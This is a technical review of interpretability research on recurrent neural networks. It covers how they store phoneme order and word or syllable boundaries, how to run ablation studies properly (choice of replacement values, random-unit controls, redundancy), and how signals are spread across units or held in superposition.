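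Alishahi and colleagues also tested whether the network recognised a phoneme in different syllables. "Me" and "my" share a consonant and "be" and "me" share a vowel, but "be" and "my" have no phoneme in common, so the network should represent "my" as closer to "me" than to "be". The second recurrent layer got 84% of such comparisons right, compared with 72% for the sound input and 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 75% in the fifth layer and 67% in the final representation of the caption. Gelderloos and Chrupała had found the same decline for word boundaries in a related model. The test used syllables only as stimuli, so it did not measure whether the network registers syllable boundaries.

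### Position as size

The network that repeats words must also store the order of the phonemes, since "gum" and "mug" contain the same three. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) proposed the onion hypothesis, in which small recurrent networks store order by adding a vector to the state for each symbol. The symbol determines the vector's direction, and the symbol's position in the sequence determines its length.

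Suppose each phoneme's vector is added to the state at half the scale of the previous one. The state for "gum" is then $\mathbf{g} + \tfrac12\mathbf{u} + \tfrac14\mathbf{m}$, and the state for "mug" is $\mathbf{m} + \tfrac12\mathbf{u} + \tfrac14\mathbf{g}$. The decoder outputs the phoneme with the largest coefficient, removes it from the state, and continues with the next largest.

This hypothesis implies a way to edit the memory. To change "gum" into "gun", we add $\tfrac14(\mathbf{n}-\mathbf{m})$. In general, the edit at position $p$ is

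$$z' = z + \phi(p)\odot(x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}), \qquad \phi(p) = a\,\gamma^{p} + \beta p + b$$

where $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ are the vectors of the two symbols and $\odot$ multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. The numbers $a$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned separately for each coordinate. The main term is $a\gamma^p$, which shrinks with position if $\gamma$ is below 1.

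Csordás and colleagues tried this on networks of gated recurrent units that repeated random sequences of up to nine symbols. In networks with 64 units, the onion edit produced exactly the intended sequence 87% of the time, while an alternative edit, which assumed that each position has its own set of directions, never worked. In networks with 1,024 units, the alternative always worked and the onion edit succeeded 94% of the time. The smaller networks probably lacked the space to store each combination of symbol and position separately. With 30 symbols and nine positions, that would take 270 distinguishable directions, but only 30 are needed if size indicates position.

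### From onion to spiral

Random symbols have no consonants, vowels or forbidden sequences, so Momeni and colleagues repeated the test on the network that had learned English words. The updates shrank from one position to the next. In three untrained encoders of the same design, they stayed about the same size, so the network must have learned to shrink them.

But the direction changed as well. The updates for a given phoneme were similar at neighbouring positions and almost at right angles at distant ones, whereas the onion hypothesis requires the direction to stay the same. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed the spiral hypothesis, in which position affects both size and direction. They grouped the coordinates of the state into pairs and rotated the two scale factors of each pair by an angle that grows with position:

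$$\phi_1(p) = s_1(p)\cos(p\omega) - s_2(p)\sin(p\omega)$$
$$\phi_2(p) = s_1(p)\sin(p\omega) + s_2(p)\cos(p\omega)$$

Here $s_k(p) = a_k\gamma_k^{p} + b_k$, with $a_k > 0$ and $0 < \gamma_k < 1$, and each pair rotates at its own speed $\omega$. The formula rotates the scale factors, not the phoneme's own vector, so it multiplies each coordinate of that vector by a wave that shrinks as the word goes on.

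They tested the hypotheses by replacing one phoneme in the state and checking whether the decoder then produced exactly the intended sequence:

| Assumption behind the edit | Success, real word into invented one (%) | Success, invented word into real one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbouring positions | 17.3 | 22.7 |
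| Onion | 63.1 | 90.1 |
| Spiral | 72.3 | 92.7 |

The spiral edit has fewer learned parameters than the onion edit, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its advantage. Most of the advantage comes from the fourth position onwards, where the scale factors have become small and hard to tell apart. Adding the rotation to a purely shrinking scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the onion formula, which also has the term $\beta p$, lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%.

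Other choices mattered about as much as the rotation. The edit learns a vector for each phoneme, and Momeni and colleagues initialized these vectors with the average updates. Initializing them with the network's own input vectors instead raised the spiral edit's accuracy from 72% to 81%. They used the same initialization for every formula they compared, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute percentages depend on that choice. When the original and the target were both real words, the onion edit scored 99.4% and the spiral edit 99.6%. The decoder was trained only on real words, so a roughly correct state is probably enough for it to produce one.

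The order of the phonemes turned out to be in the cell values. Editing only these worked almost as well as editing the whole state, while editing only the activations never worked. A search for units that track position should therefore include the cell values, not just the activations. (Recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences showed a similar decline in size and a similar separation of consonants from vowels, but there were too few repetitions of each phoneme to test for rotation.)

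### Edits that break the rules of English

Phonotactics is the set of rules and tendencies that determine which sound sequences a language allows. Pimentel, Roark and Cotterell (2020), in *Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs*, cite a classic example from Chomsky and Halle. "Brick" is an English word, "blick" isn't one but could be, and "bnick" could not. When Momeni and colleagues replaced phonemes at random, many of the results were more like "bnick". To find out whether this mattered, they filtered the target sequences:

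| Target sequences allowed | Spiral edit successful (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 72.2 |
| Only consonant-vowel patterns found in the training words | 74.3 |
| Only pairs of phonemes found in the training words | 77.2 |
| Only triples of phonemes found in the training words | 86.6 |

Edits failed more often when they would have produced a sequence that is illegal in English. The failure rate was 27.8% with no legality filter and 13.4% with the strictest one. Since the unfiltered set also includes legal sequences, the failure rate for illegal ones must have been higher than 27.8%.

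The network could repeat all of these sequences when it read them normally, so the decoder can produce illegal words. The problem must be that the edited state differs from the one the network would form itself. This suggests that a phoneme's contribution depends on its neighbours as well as its position, and that the formula, which ignores the neighbours, is less accurate for unusual combinations. Momeni and colleagues concluded that the statistics of English had shaped how the network stores position.

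Filtering by consonant-vowel pattern raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, compared with 14.4 for triples. We might expect a larger gain if the network arranged phonemes in a syllable template with slots for consonants and vowels. But the small gain is only weak evidence against such a template, because English words have so many different patterns that this filter may have removed few edits.

### Position in the word or in the syllable

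Momeni and colleagues counted positions from the start of each word. If update size depended on position in the syllable, it should jump at the start of a second syllable. Their averages fall steadily, but second syllables begin at different places in different words, so averaging could hide any jumps. A better test would compare the same phoneme at the same position in words with different syllable structures. For example, /k/ is the fourth phoneme of both "milk" and "napkin", but it ends a syllable in "milk" and begins one in "napkin".

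The network's errors provide a little evidence about syllables. Dager and colleagues had it repeat made-up strings with two consonants before or after a vowel. It made fewer errors when the more sonorous (roughly, louder) consonant was next to the vowel, as in "pla" and "alp". The effect was modest, with correlations of 0.26 for consonants before the vowel and 0.11 for those after it. The preferred order reverses after the vowel, so it can't come from a general preference for certain consonant sequences. However, each string was a complete input, so the network could have learned which consonants tend to start and end words, without representing syllables.

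Dager and colleagues also looked for units with a specific function by setting the output of one unit at a time to zero. Most of these lesions left the network with an error rate below 20%. Two had much larger effects:

- Without unit 49, the network got up to 80% of words wrong, mostly because it stopped too early. It lost the final /k/ of "framework" and the last two phonemes of "fishing".
- Without unit 31, it substituted phonemes or put them in the wrong order. In the ordering errors, it was usually vowels that changed places.

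The errors don't follow syllables, which suggests that unit 49 doesn't track syllable boundaries. The cut in "framework", for example, falls inside the second syllable. The network usually stopped between the fourth and eighth phonemes, and the researchers found no connection with anything other than length. They trained ten more networks from different random starting points, and in every one the most important unit had the same effect. This training task therefore seems to reliably produce one unit that helps keep the decoder from ending a word too soon.

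The effect of unit 31 fits the geometry that Momeni and colleagues found. If vowels have similar directions, damaging the information about order could easily make the decoder confuse one vowel with another while the consonants stay in place. This would also suggest that the network treats vowels as a class. Neither lesion points to a unit for syllable edges, and Dager and colleagues didn't report one.

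### Networks that learn phonotactics

Researchers also use recurrent networks to measure how strict a language's phonotactics are. Pimentel and colleagues trained phoneme-level LSTMs on words for the same 1,016 basic concepts in 106 languages, training on about 812 concepts at a time. They measured the average surprisal, in bits per phoneme, on words the model had not seen. Languages with more predictable phonemes tended to have longer words, with a correlation of −0.74 between bits per phoneme and average word length. The correlation was −0.67 when they used a model that saw only the last two phonemes. The number of phonemes in a language had a correlation of −0.05 with average word length.

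These models can capture rules that cross syllables. One is vowel harmony: in most Turkish words, the vowels are either all pronounced at the back of the mouth, as in "kulak" ("ear"), or all at the front, as in "köpek" ("dog"). To predict the second vowel, a model has to retain whether the first was front or back while it processes the consonant between them. To measure how much harmony helps prediction, Pimentel and colleagues built artificial versions of ten languages by replacing each vowel with a random one, which destroys the harmony but keeps the syllable structure.

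Separating vowels from consonants would help a model here, because the rule concerns only vowels. But the study uses the LSTM as a measuring tool and doesn't examine its hidden units, so we can't tell from it whether the network represents syllables.

### Syllables as input

In *Syllable-aware Neural Language Models*, Assylbekov and colleagues (2017) found that models given syllables directly failed to beat character-aware ones. Their models predict words and compute a vector for each word from its syllables. One version reads the syllables in order with an LSTM, and another combines them with a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns. The result is some evidence against syllables being both very useful for prediction and hard to work out from letters, since giving them to a model should then help.

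There are at least two explanations. A model that receives characters may already extract whatever is useful about syllables, or syllables may add little to word prediction. The comparison also involves a trade-off in size, because a syllable model needs a vector for each syllable and a language has many more syllables than letters. The comparison doesn't show what happens inside a character-level model. *Revisiting Neural Language Modelling with Syllables* (2020) notes that the failure was in models with a fixed vocabulary of whole words, and tests syllables in models that can generate any word.

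### No known syllable-edge unit

The method Hahn and Baroni used to find word-boundary units would also work for syllables, given a dictionary that divides words into syllables. No published study seems to have found a syllable-boundary unit in a character-level language model. This is only weak evidence that such units don't exist, because few researchers seem to have looked for them.

The closest result concerns consonant gradation in Finnish, which weakens certain consonants in some forms of a word. For example, "katu" ("street") becomes "kadun" ("of the street"). The weaker consonant typically appears when its syllable ends in another consonant, as "dun" does. *Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Processes?* (2021) reports that a single dimension of one network's hidden state was strongly associated with gradation. The researchers could turn gradation off by scaling the dimensions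 most associated with it, so that the network left the consonant unchanged.

A network needs some information about the syllable, or at least about the ending, to apply gradation correctly. But the unit follows a particular consonant change that happens only in some syllables, so it does not mark syllable edges in general. It also comes from a network that produces forms of given words, not from a language model.

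### A test for a syllable unit

A unit that correlates strongly with syllable edges might only be detecting vowels. In a language where every syllable is a consonant followed by a vowel, each vowel ends a syllable, so a vowel detector and a detector of syllable ends would behave identically. English syllables are more varied, but the two detectors would still overlap a great deal.

To distinguish them, we need words in which the letters around a given position match but the syllable boundaries differ. "Druid" has two syllables, divided between "u" and "i", while the "ui" in "cruise" is a single vowel sound. In both words, the "i" is the fourth letter and completes the sequence "rui". A vowel detector, a unit that counts letters, and a unit that responds only to the last three letters should therefore each respond the same way to the "i" in both words.

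The letters "dru" don't determine whether the syllable has ended, because the word could still be "drum" or "drug". Once the next letter is "i", "druid" is almost the only possibility. The test should therefore look for a unit that responds to the first letter of a new syllable.

A second set of words should match in their pattern of consonants and vowels. "Motley" divides as "mot-ley" and "duplex" as "du-plex", so the "l" begins a syllable only in "motley". ("Butler" would be a poor substitute, because it begins with "but", and boundary units respond to familiar words inside longer ones.) The predictions for the two pairs are:

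| What the unit responds to | "i" in "druid" and "cruise" | "l" in "motley" and "duplex" |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels | High in both | Low in both |
| Consonant-vowel pattern | Same in both | Same in both |
| Last three letters | Same in both | May differ |
| Start of a syllable | High only in "druid" | High only in "motley" |

Researchers would need dozens of pairs, not just one of each kind, because a unit could respond to "druid" for reasons unrelated to syllables. A syllable unit's activation should differ in the same direction in nearly all of the pairs. Researchers should also choose the unit using half of the pairs and test it on the other half, so that it can't pass by luck.

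Pairs like "druid" and "cruise" exist only because English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. This also makes the test demanding, since a network that reads only letters gets no direct information about how a word sounds. Training would teach it to distinguish the two kinds of "ui" only if the difference helped it predict later letters. A phoneme-level model would avoid this problem, but "druid" has two vowel phonemes where "cruise" has one, so their nearby symbols would no longer match. For such a model, the useful comparisons are pairs like "motley" and "duplex", which differ in how their consonants are divided between syllables.

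## Testing by ablation whether a model uses a unit

To find out whether a model's predictions depend on a unit, researchers can ablate the unit: they overwrite its activation with a value that carries no information about the text and measure how much worse the model predicts. For a recurrent network, the basic procedure is:

1. Run a text through the intact model and record the surprisal of every character.
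2. Run the same text again. After each character, let the network compute the unit's activation as usual, then replace it before any other part of the network receives it.
3. For each character, subtract the first surprisal from the second.

The weights and text are the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the replaced value. But what the difference means depends on which value the researchers replace, when they replace it, and what they put in its place.

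### Cell value or activation

An LSTM unit stores its memory in the cell value $c_t$, but only its activation $h_t$ reaches the output layer and, at the next step, the gates of every unit in the layer.

Replacing a unit's activation at every character removes the unit completely, because no other unit receives its cell value. Replacing the cell value at every character may not remove it completely, because if the replacement is a constant other than zero, the output gate still opens and closes and the activation still varies with the text. A unit whose output gate opens mainly at word ends would keep much of its boundary signal.

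Researchers can also intervene at a single character. Replacing the unit's activation there leaves the cell value intact, so the unit recovers at the next step, whereas replacing the cell value overwrites what the unit had stored. In the hand-built letter counter, erasing the cell value in the middle of a word would leave the count too low until the next space.

Replacing a unit's activation at a single character shows where a drop in prediction accuracy comes from, but it can miss effects that build up slowly. Replacing it at every character catches those effects, but the other units then compute from altered input for the whole text, and the hidden state may reach combinations of activations that never occur normally. A useful compromise is to replace the activation only where it feeds the output layer. The recurrent connections still receive the original value, so this isolates the unit's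 direct effect on each prediction.

### What to put in its place

Ablation most often replaces a unit's activation with zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model.

Suppose a model reads text without spaces, in which one letter in five ends a word. One unit has an activation of 1 at word ends and 0 elsewhere, and the model relies on it entirely to judge whether a new word starts next. It gives that event a probability of $\sigma(6h - 3)$, which is 0.95 at word ends and 0.05 elsewhere. The table shows how much ablating the unit raises the loss on this one question:

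| Replacement | Rise on word-initial characters (bits) | Rise on other characters (bits) | Average rise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.33 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| The unit's mean (0.2) | 2.75 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Value from a random position | 3.46 | 0.87 | 1.38 |
| Best constant (0.27) | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

This unit is normally zero inside words, so setting it to zero makes the model predict after every letter that the word continues, and the loss rises only on word-initial characters. If training had instead produced a unit that is 0 at word ends and −1 elsewhere, with the output weights adjusted to match, it would carry the same information. But setting that unit to zero would make the model predict a new word after every letter. The loss would then rise only on non-initial characters, by 4.33 bits, or 3.46 bits averaged over all characters. Replacing the unit's value with its mean gives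 the same result in both versions.

The mean is a reasonable choice because, as *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues, it is the most general estimate of a value that the rest of the network doesn't receive. But some units are rarely near their mean. The values of the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found cluster around one point for positive reviews and another for negative ones, with few in between. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the unit's most common value instead. For the boundary unit in the example, that would be 0, which has the drawback just described.

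Resample ablation replaces the unit's value with its value from another text, so the replacement is always a value the unit really takes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice. However, the replacement may not fit the rest of the hidden state, and in the example it does about twice as much damage as the mean. This is because it often strongly indicates something false, so the test measures the harm of false information as well as the loss of true information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses optimisation to find the constant that does the least damage.

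Researchers also have to decide which texts to average over. Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the chosen texts, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). This could be useful for boundary units, which are easy to confuse with letter detectors. If we replace a unit's activation after each "e" with its average after "e", and do the same for every other letter, the unit still indicates the current letter. Any rise in loss must come from removing the information the unit carried beyond the current letter.

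### Damage from a unit that carries no information

Setting a unit to zero can also raise the loss when the unit carries no information about the text. Suppose a unit's activation is always 0.8 and its output weight for the letter "e" is 5. The unit always adds 4 to the score for "e", and training has adjusted the other weights to this. Where the model gives "e" a probability of 0.10, setting the unit to zero lowers the probability to 0.002, and the loss on an "e" rises from 3.3 bits to 8.9. If one character in ten at such points is an "e", the average loss there rises by about 0.43 bits per character. Replacing the activation with its mean, which is also 0.8, would leave the loss unchanged.

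Zeroing a unit is especially risky when the network was never trained with zeroed units. Some networks are trained this way, using dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used dropout but applied it to the hidden layer's input, so it didn't train the model to work without the word unit's output.

Setting a unit to its mean activation can do significantly more damage than setting it to zero, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found in networks that classify photographs. The units in those networks can't go below zero, so zero may have been one of their most common values. It is safest to try at least two replacement values and to distrust a result that appears with only one of them.

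### Where the loss rises

An average over all characters can hide what a unit does. Suppose that ablating a unit raises the loss by 0.30 bits on word-initial characters, which make up a fifth of the text, and by 0.02 bits on all the others. The average rise is

$$0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.076 \text{ bits.}$$

Ablating the first unit raises the loss fifteen times as much at the start of a word as elsewhere, and word-initial characters account for 79% of the total increase. A unit whose ablation raised the loss by 0.076 bits on every character would have the same average effect, but it would have no particular connection to words.

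Studies that ablate a boundary unit should report the loss separately for word-initial, word-internal and word-final characters, and for spaces if the text has them. The unit is active on the last letter of a word, when the model is predicting the next character, so ablating it should raise the loss on word-initial characters in text without spaces and on the spaces in text with them. A rise inside words would suggest that the network also uses the signal later, to keep track of where the current word began.

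The separate figures also show changes that cancel out in the overall figure. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes earlier work on image classifiers in which removing a unit lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Similarly, removing a boundary unit might worsen a model's predictions at real word starts but improve them after "the" in "they", where the unit had wrongly signaled a boundary.

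Even if ablating a unit harms predictions fifteen times as much at word starts as elsewhere, the unit may not track word boundaries. Word-initial characters are the hardest to predict, so ablating almost any active unit might do more harm there. The unit should be compared with random units whose activations have a similar mean and spread, since fixing a unit at its mean does little harm if its activation hardly varies. If the typical random unit shows a twelvefold difference, a fifteenfold one is weak evidence of a boundary unit.

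*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) shows why such controls matter. Ablating hidden states that the researchers had identified as important for grammar lowered accuracy on a grammar test, but ablating random hidden states lowered it by almost the same amount. The chosen states mattered more only when the model had first read priming text, in which case ablating them lowered accuracy by nearly 5%. Without the random controls, the first result would have looked like evidence that the chosen states were where the model stores its grammar.

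### Two units for singular and plural

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough ablation study of single units in a recurrent language model, though it concerns grammar. The model it studied predicts the next word and has two layers of 650 units each. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the model has to retain the information that "boys" is plural until it reaches the verb, even though the nearest noun, "car", is singular. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

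They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. Only two of them consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the hardest sentences. The table shows percentages correct, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%:

| Beginning of sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
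| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues called them the plural unit and the singular unit. Setting the units to zero may have contributed to this division. Each unit's input gate opens mainly for subjects of its own number, so its cell value probably stays near zero for subjects of the other number. If so, zeroing the plural unit imitates a singular subject, just as zeroing the boundary unit in the earlier example imitates the middle of a word. It could therefore hardly harm sentences with singular subjects. Repeating the test with each unit set to its mean would show whether each one really matters for only one number.

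Other evidence supports the ablation results. The two units have clearly different output weights for singular and plural verbs, as expected if the model uses them to choose between the forms. Another unit, which stays active from the subject to the verb, has unusually strong connections to the two units' gates. These connections keep the forget gates open and the input gates closed, so the nouns in between don't overwrite the stored number. The main findings also held in models trained from other random starting points.

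The study also shows that averaging over different kinds of sentences can hide a unit's importance. On a mixed set of sentences from real text, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. A test on that set alone would have missed the singular unit, even though removing it brings accuracy close to chance on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets".

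*Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of this research, reports that the mechanism can't handle several long-distance agreements nested inside each other. While the two units store the grammatical number of the outer subject, the model has to rely on cruder units for the inner one, which nearby nouns easily disrupt.

### The sentiment unit

The role of the sentiment unit, the best-known single unit in a byte-level language model, is less clear. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, then used its final state to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They concluded that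 almost all the information the model keeps about sentiment is in that one unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by leaving the unit out and training a new classifier on the other 4,095. They used four collections of reviews:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford treebank (%) | Rotten Tomatoes (%) | Customer reviews (%) | IMDB (%) |
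|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and on the Stanford data accuracy rose slightly, so the other units hold nearly all the same information. Radford and colleagues' conclusion doesn't follow from their result, because a single unit can match the full set even if hundreds of others carry the same information.

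Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each with 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them did better than the sentiment unit alone, but each had a hundred times as many units. The need for around a hundred ordinary units to match the sentiment unit suggests that it is quite unusual.

More importantly, neither of these tests ablates the unit in the language model. The unit was still active while the network read each review and could influence the other units. Only the classifier lost access to it, and the new classifier could learn to get the same information from the other units. The language model's output layer can't do that, because its weights are fixed. So the unit is unnecessary for classifying reviews, but we don't know how much worse the model would predict the next byte without it.

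Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 or −1 for every step while the model generated text, rather than ablating it. The model wrote positive reviews with the unit at 1 and negative ones with it at −1, although some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. This shows that the unit can influence what the model writes, but not how much the model normally depends on it, because a unit held at an extreme value for a whole review may have far more influence than it does in ordinary text.

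### Selectivity is a poor guide to importance

The boundary units came to light because their activity matched word ends unusually well. Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond selectively are also the ones a network needs, using image classifiers. For each unit, they took its mean activation for the class it responded to most, $\mu_{\max}$, and its mean activation for all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$, and computed

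$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

A unit's selectivity is 1 if it responds to a single class and 0 if it responds equally to all. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss after zeroing it was only 0.095. In networks that classify small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

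Because the researchers measured the loss over all classes together, this result can hide damage to particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured each class separately and found that removing a unit often harmed a few of them. As a control, the paper rotated the activations at random to get directions that each mixed many units. Removing one of these directions did less damage to particular classes than removing a real unit, but the difference in overall accuracy was small.

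For boundary units, this means that a correlation of 0.58 or 0.69 with word ends is weak evidence of how much the loss would rise without the unit. The comparison is inexact because a boundary unit tracks a property of the text that the model never has to output, while Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for the classes that the network was trained to output. They caution that their results may not extend to units selective for other features.

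### Backup copies

When ablating a unit has little effect, other units may be doing the same job. Suppose the earlier model that judges whether a new word starts next has ten identical boundary units instead of one, each with a tenth of the original weight. Its predictions stay the same. Replacing all ten units with their means raises the average loss by 0.67 bits, as replacing the single unit did. Replacing just one of the ten raises it by 0.015 bits, about 44 times less. A researcher who ablated the ten units one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

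When Lakretz and colleagues studied number units, ablating any single unit did little harm on short sentences such as "the boy greets", even though the model needs the subject's number to choose the verb form. They identified ten other units that follow the number of the most recent noun. Ablating all ten together reduced accuracy on these easy sentences significantly more than 1,000 ablations of ten random units did.

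*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a language model built with logic-like units. One unit distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.0014 bits. The researchers then removed the whole direction in the layer's output that separates the two kinds, which deletes the signal from every unit that carries it. This damaged the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. For a unit that tracks sentence boundaries, removing its direction did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one, and the damage was 4.2 times as large at the relevant positions.

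These ratios probably overstate the effect of ablation. A random direction in a large layer may capture very little of the layer's activity, so removing almost any direction along which the activations vary a lot could seem to hurt performance a lot by comparison. A control direction with the same amount of variation would be fairer. Even so, the contrast with the single-unit result is large enough to show that a null result from one unit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the unit tracks.

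### Retraining without the units

Another way to test whether units matter is to train a network without them. Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein (2019) did this in *Character Eyes* for networks that label words with their parts of speech in 24 languages. They trained new networks with different numbers of units for reading in each direction. Marone (2018) calls these experiments ablation tests in an undergraduate thesis with the same title, although the researchers did not overwrite any units in a trained network.

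The standard network reads the letters of a word with 64 forward units, which start at the beginning, and 64 backward units, which start at the end. To find which units distinguish parts of speech, Pinter and colleagues computed the mutual information between each unit's average activity on a word and the word's part of speech. They ranked the units by this score and examined the top-ranked units that together made up half of the total score. Backward units made up 80% of this group in English, which marks grammar mostly with suffixes, while forward units made up 71% in Coptic, which favours prefixes.

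The obvious prediction is that English would do best with only backward units and Coptic with only forward ones. Neither prediction held up well:

| Languages | 64 forward, 64 backward (%) | Change with 128 forward (points) | Change with 128 backward (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.65 | +0.21 | +0.22 |
| Coptic | 92.58 | +0.52 | +0.33 |
| Strongly suffixing languages | 94.50 | +0.22 | −0.02 |
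| Agglutinative languages | 91.58 | +0.59 | −0.15 |
| All 24 languages | 93.85 | +0.25 | −0.01 |

Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, build words by joining clearly separable morphemes. Models did equally well on English with forward or backward units. On suffixing languages as a group, they did better with forward units, although backward units often had higher scores. In slides on the study, Pinter and colleagues say their score may not measure how important a unit is. They also note that the one-directional networks have the advantage of more connections. Each unit connects to every unit in its own direction, so 128 units in one direction have 16,384 pairwise connections, while two groups of 64 have 8,192.

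Ablation shows whether a trained network depends on a unit. Finding out whether good performance requires such units takes retraining, because a new network can learn another way to do the task. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes the same distinction for image classifiers. For example, a character-level model trained with a penalty on boundary units might predict as well as a normal one, even if the normal one would do badly without its boundary unit.

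### The boundary units themselves

No published study seems to have ablated a word-boundary unit in a character-level language model, so it remains untested whether the models studied by Kementchedjhieva and Lopez and by Hahn and Baroni use their boundary units to predict characters.

The closest experiment is Dager and colleagues' study of a network that repeats words. Removing a single unit, unit 49, had a specific effect. Errors rose steeply with word length (a correlation of 0.67) but were about as common for real words as for invented ones, and the network still preferred certain consonant sequences. Removing units from the encoder, which reads the word, did more harm than removing them from the decoder, and they suggested that the encoder has less redundancy. But they only tested replacing a unit's activation with zero, and their network learned to stop at the end of each word, unlike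 a language model that reads continuous text.

Ablating the boundary units could have a large effect or a small one. Hahn and Baroni's LSTM units did nearly as well as the full layer at finding word ends in running text, so the models may rely on them heavily. But the sentiment unit also did nearly as well as the full set of units, and a classifier did almost as well without it.

The experiment would need no new training. Researchers could replace the boundary unit's activation with its mean for each letter, measure the rise in loss on word-initial and other characters, and compare both with the results for a few hundred similar units. They could also force the unit high or low, as Radford and colleagues did for sentiment. If the model uses the unit, then after "the" in text without spaces, a low value should make the "y" of "they" more likely, and a high value should favour letters that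 often start words. If neither intervention had any effect, researchers could then ablate the boundary unit together with the units that correlate with it most strongly, in case they are copies.

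## Boundary information spread over many units

Researchers can ablate a boundary unit only if the network has one. A network can divide a signal among its units so evenly that none of them looks like a boundary unit. This does little to hinder the network, because its output layer and hidden units take weighted sums of activations as input. Hahn and Baroni's simple recurrent networks seemed to hold much of their boundary information outside the best unit.

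### A signal that appears only in a sum

Let $b$ be 1 at the end of a word and −1 elsewhere, and let $t$ be something unrelated, such as the topic of the text. Suppose one unit's activation is $b + t$ and another's is $b - t$:

| Position | $b$ | $t$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a word | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| End of a word | 1 | −4 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Inside a word | −1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
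| Inside a word | −1 | −4 | −5 | 3 | −2 |

The sum of the two units is always $2b$, although neither unit has a consistent value at word ends. If $t$ is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3, and half of the positions are word ends, each unit correlates with word ends at only 0.32. The best threshold on one unit classifies 63% of positions correctly, while a threshold on the sum can classify them all.

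We can picture the hidden state as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The boundary signal here lies along the diagonal between the two axes, and the topic along the other diagonal. A boundary unit is the special case in which the signal lies along a single unit's axis.

Ablating unit 1 of such a pair by setting it to its mean of zero leaves a sum of $b - t$, and accuracy falls from 100% to 63%. Removing either unit therefore destroys most of the signal, even though both had looked unpromising. With backup copies, removing one unit has little effect because the others carry the same information.

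Spreading a signal over more units can make it even harder to find in any one of them. Suppose 1,000 units each have a correlation of 0.1 with word ends, and the rest of their variation is independent. Each unit alone would classify about 54% of positions correctly. The average of 100 units would classify 84% correctly, and the average of all 1,000 would classify 99.9% correctly. A search for single units that track word ends would find none, although a probe could identify word ends almost perfectly.

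There is some reason to expect recurrent networks to store signals in individual units. An LSTM applies its gates and its tanh function to each unit separately, so storing a signal in one unit isn't quite equivalent to spreading it across several. This may be part of why Hahn and Baroni's LSTMs had such good boundary units, but it can't be the whole reason, since their simple recurrent networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit.

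### More features than units

The two units above store two properties, so a change of axes would separate the properties completely. Networks may also store more properties, or features, than they have units, which researchers call superposition. The features then can't all be at right angles to each other, so reading one picks up some interference from the rest.

For example, three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

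$$\mathbf{v}_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{v}_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \mathbf{v}_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

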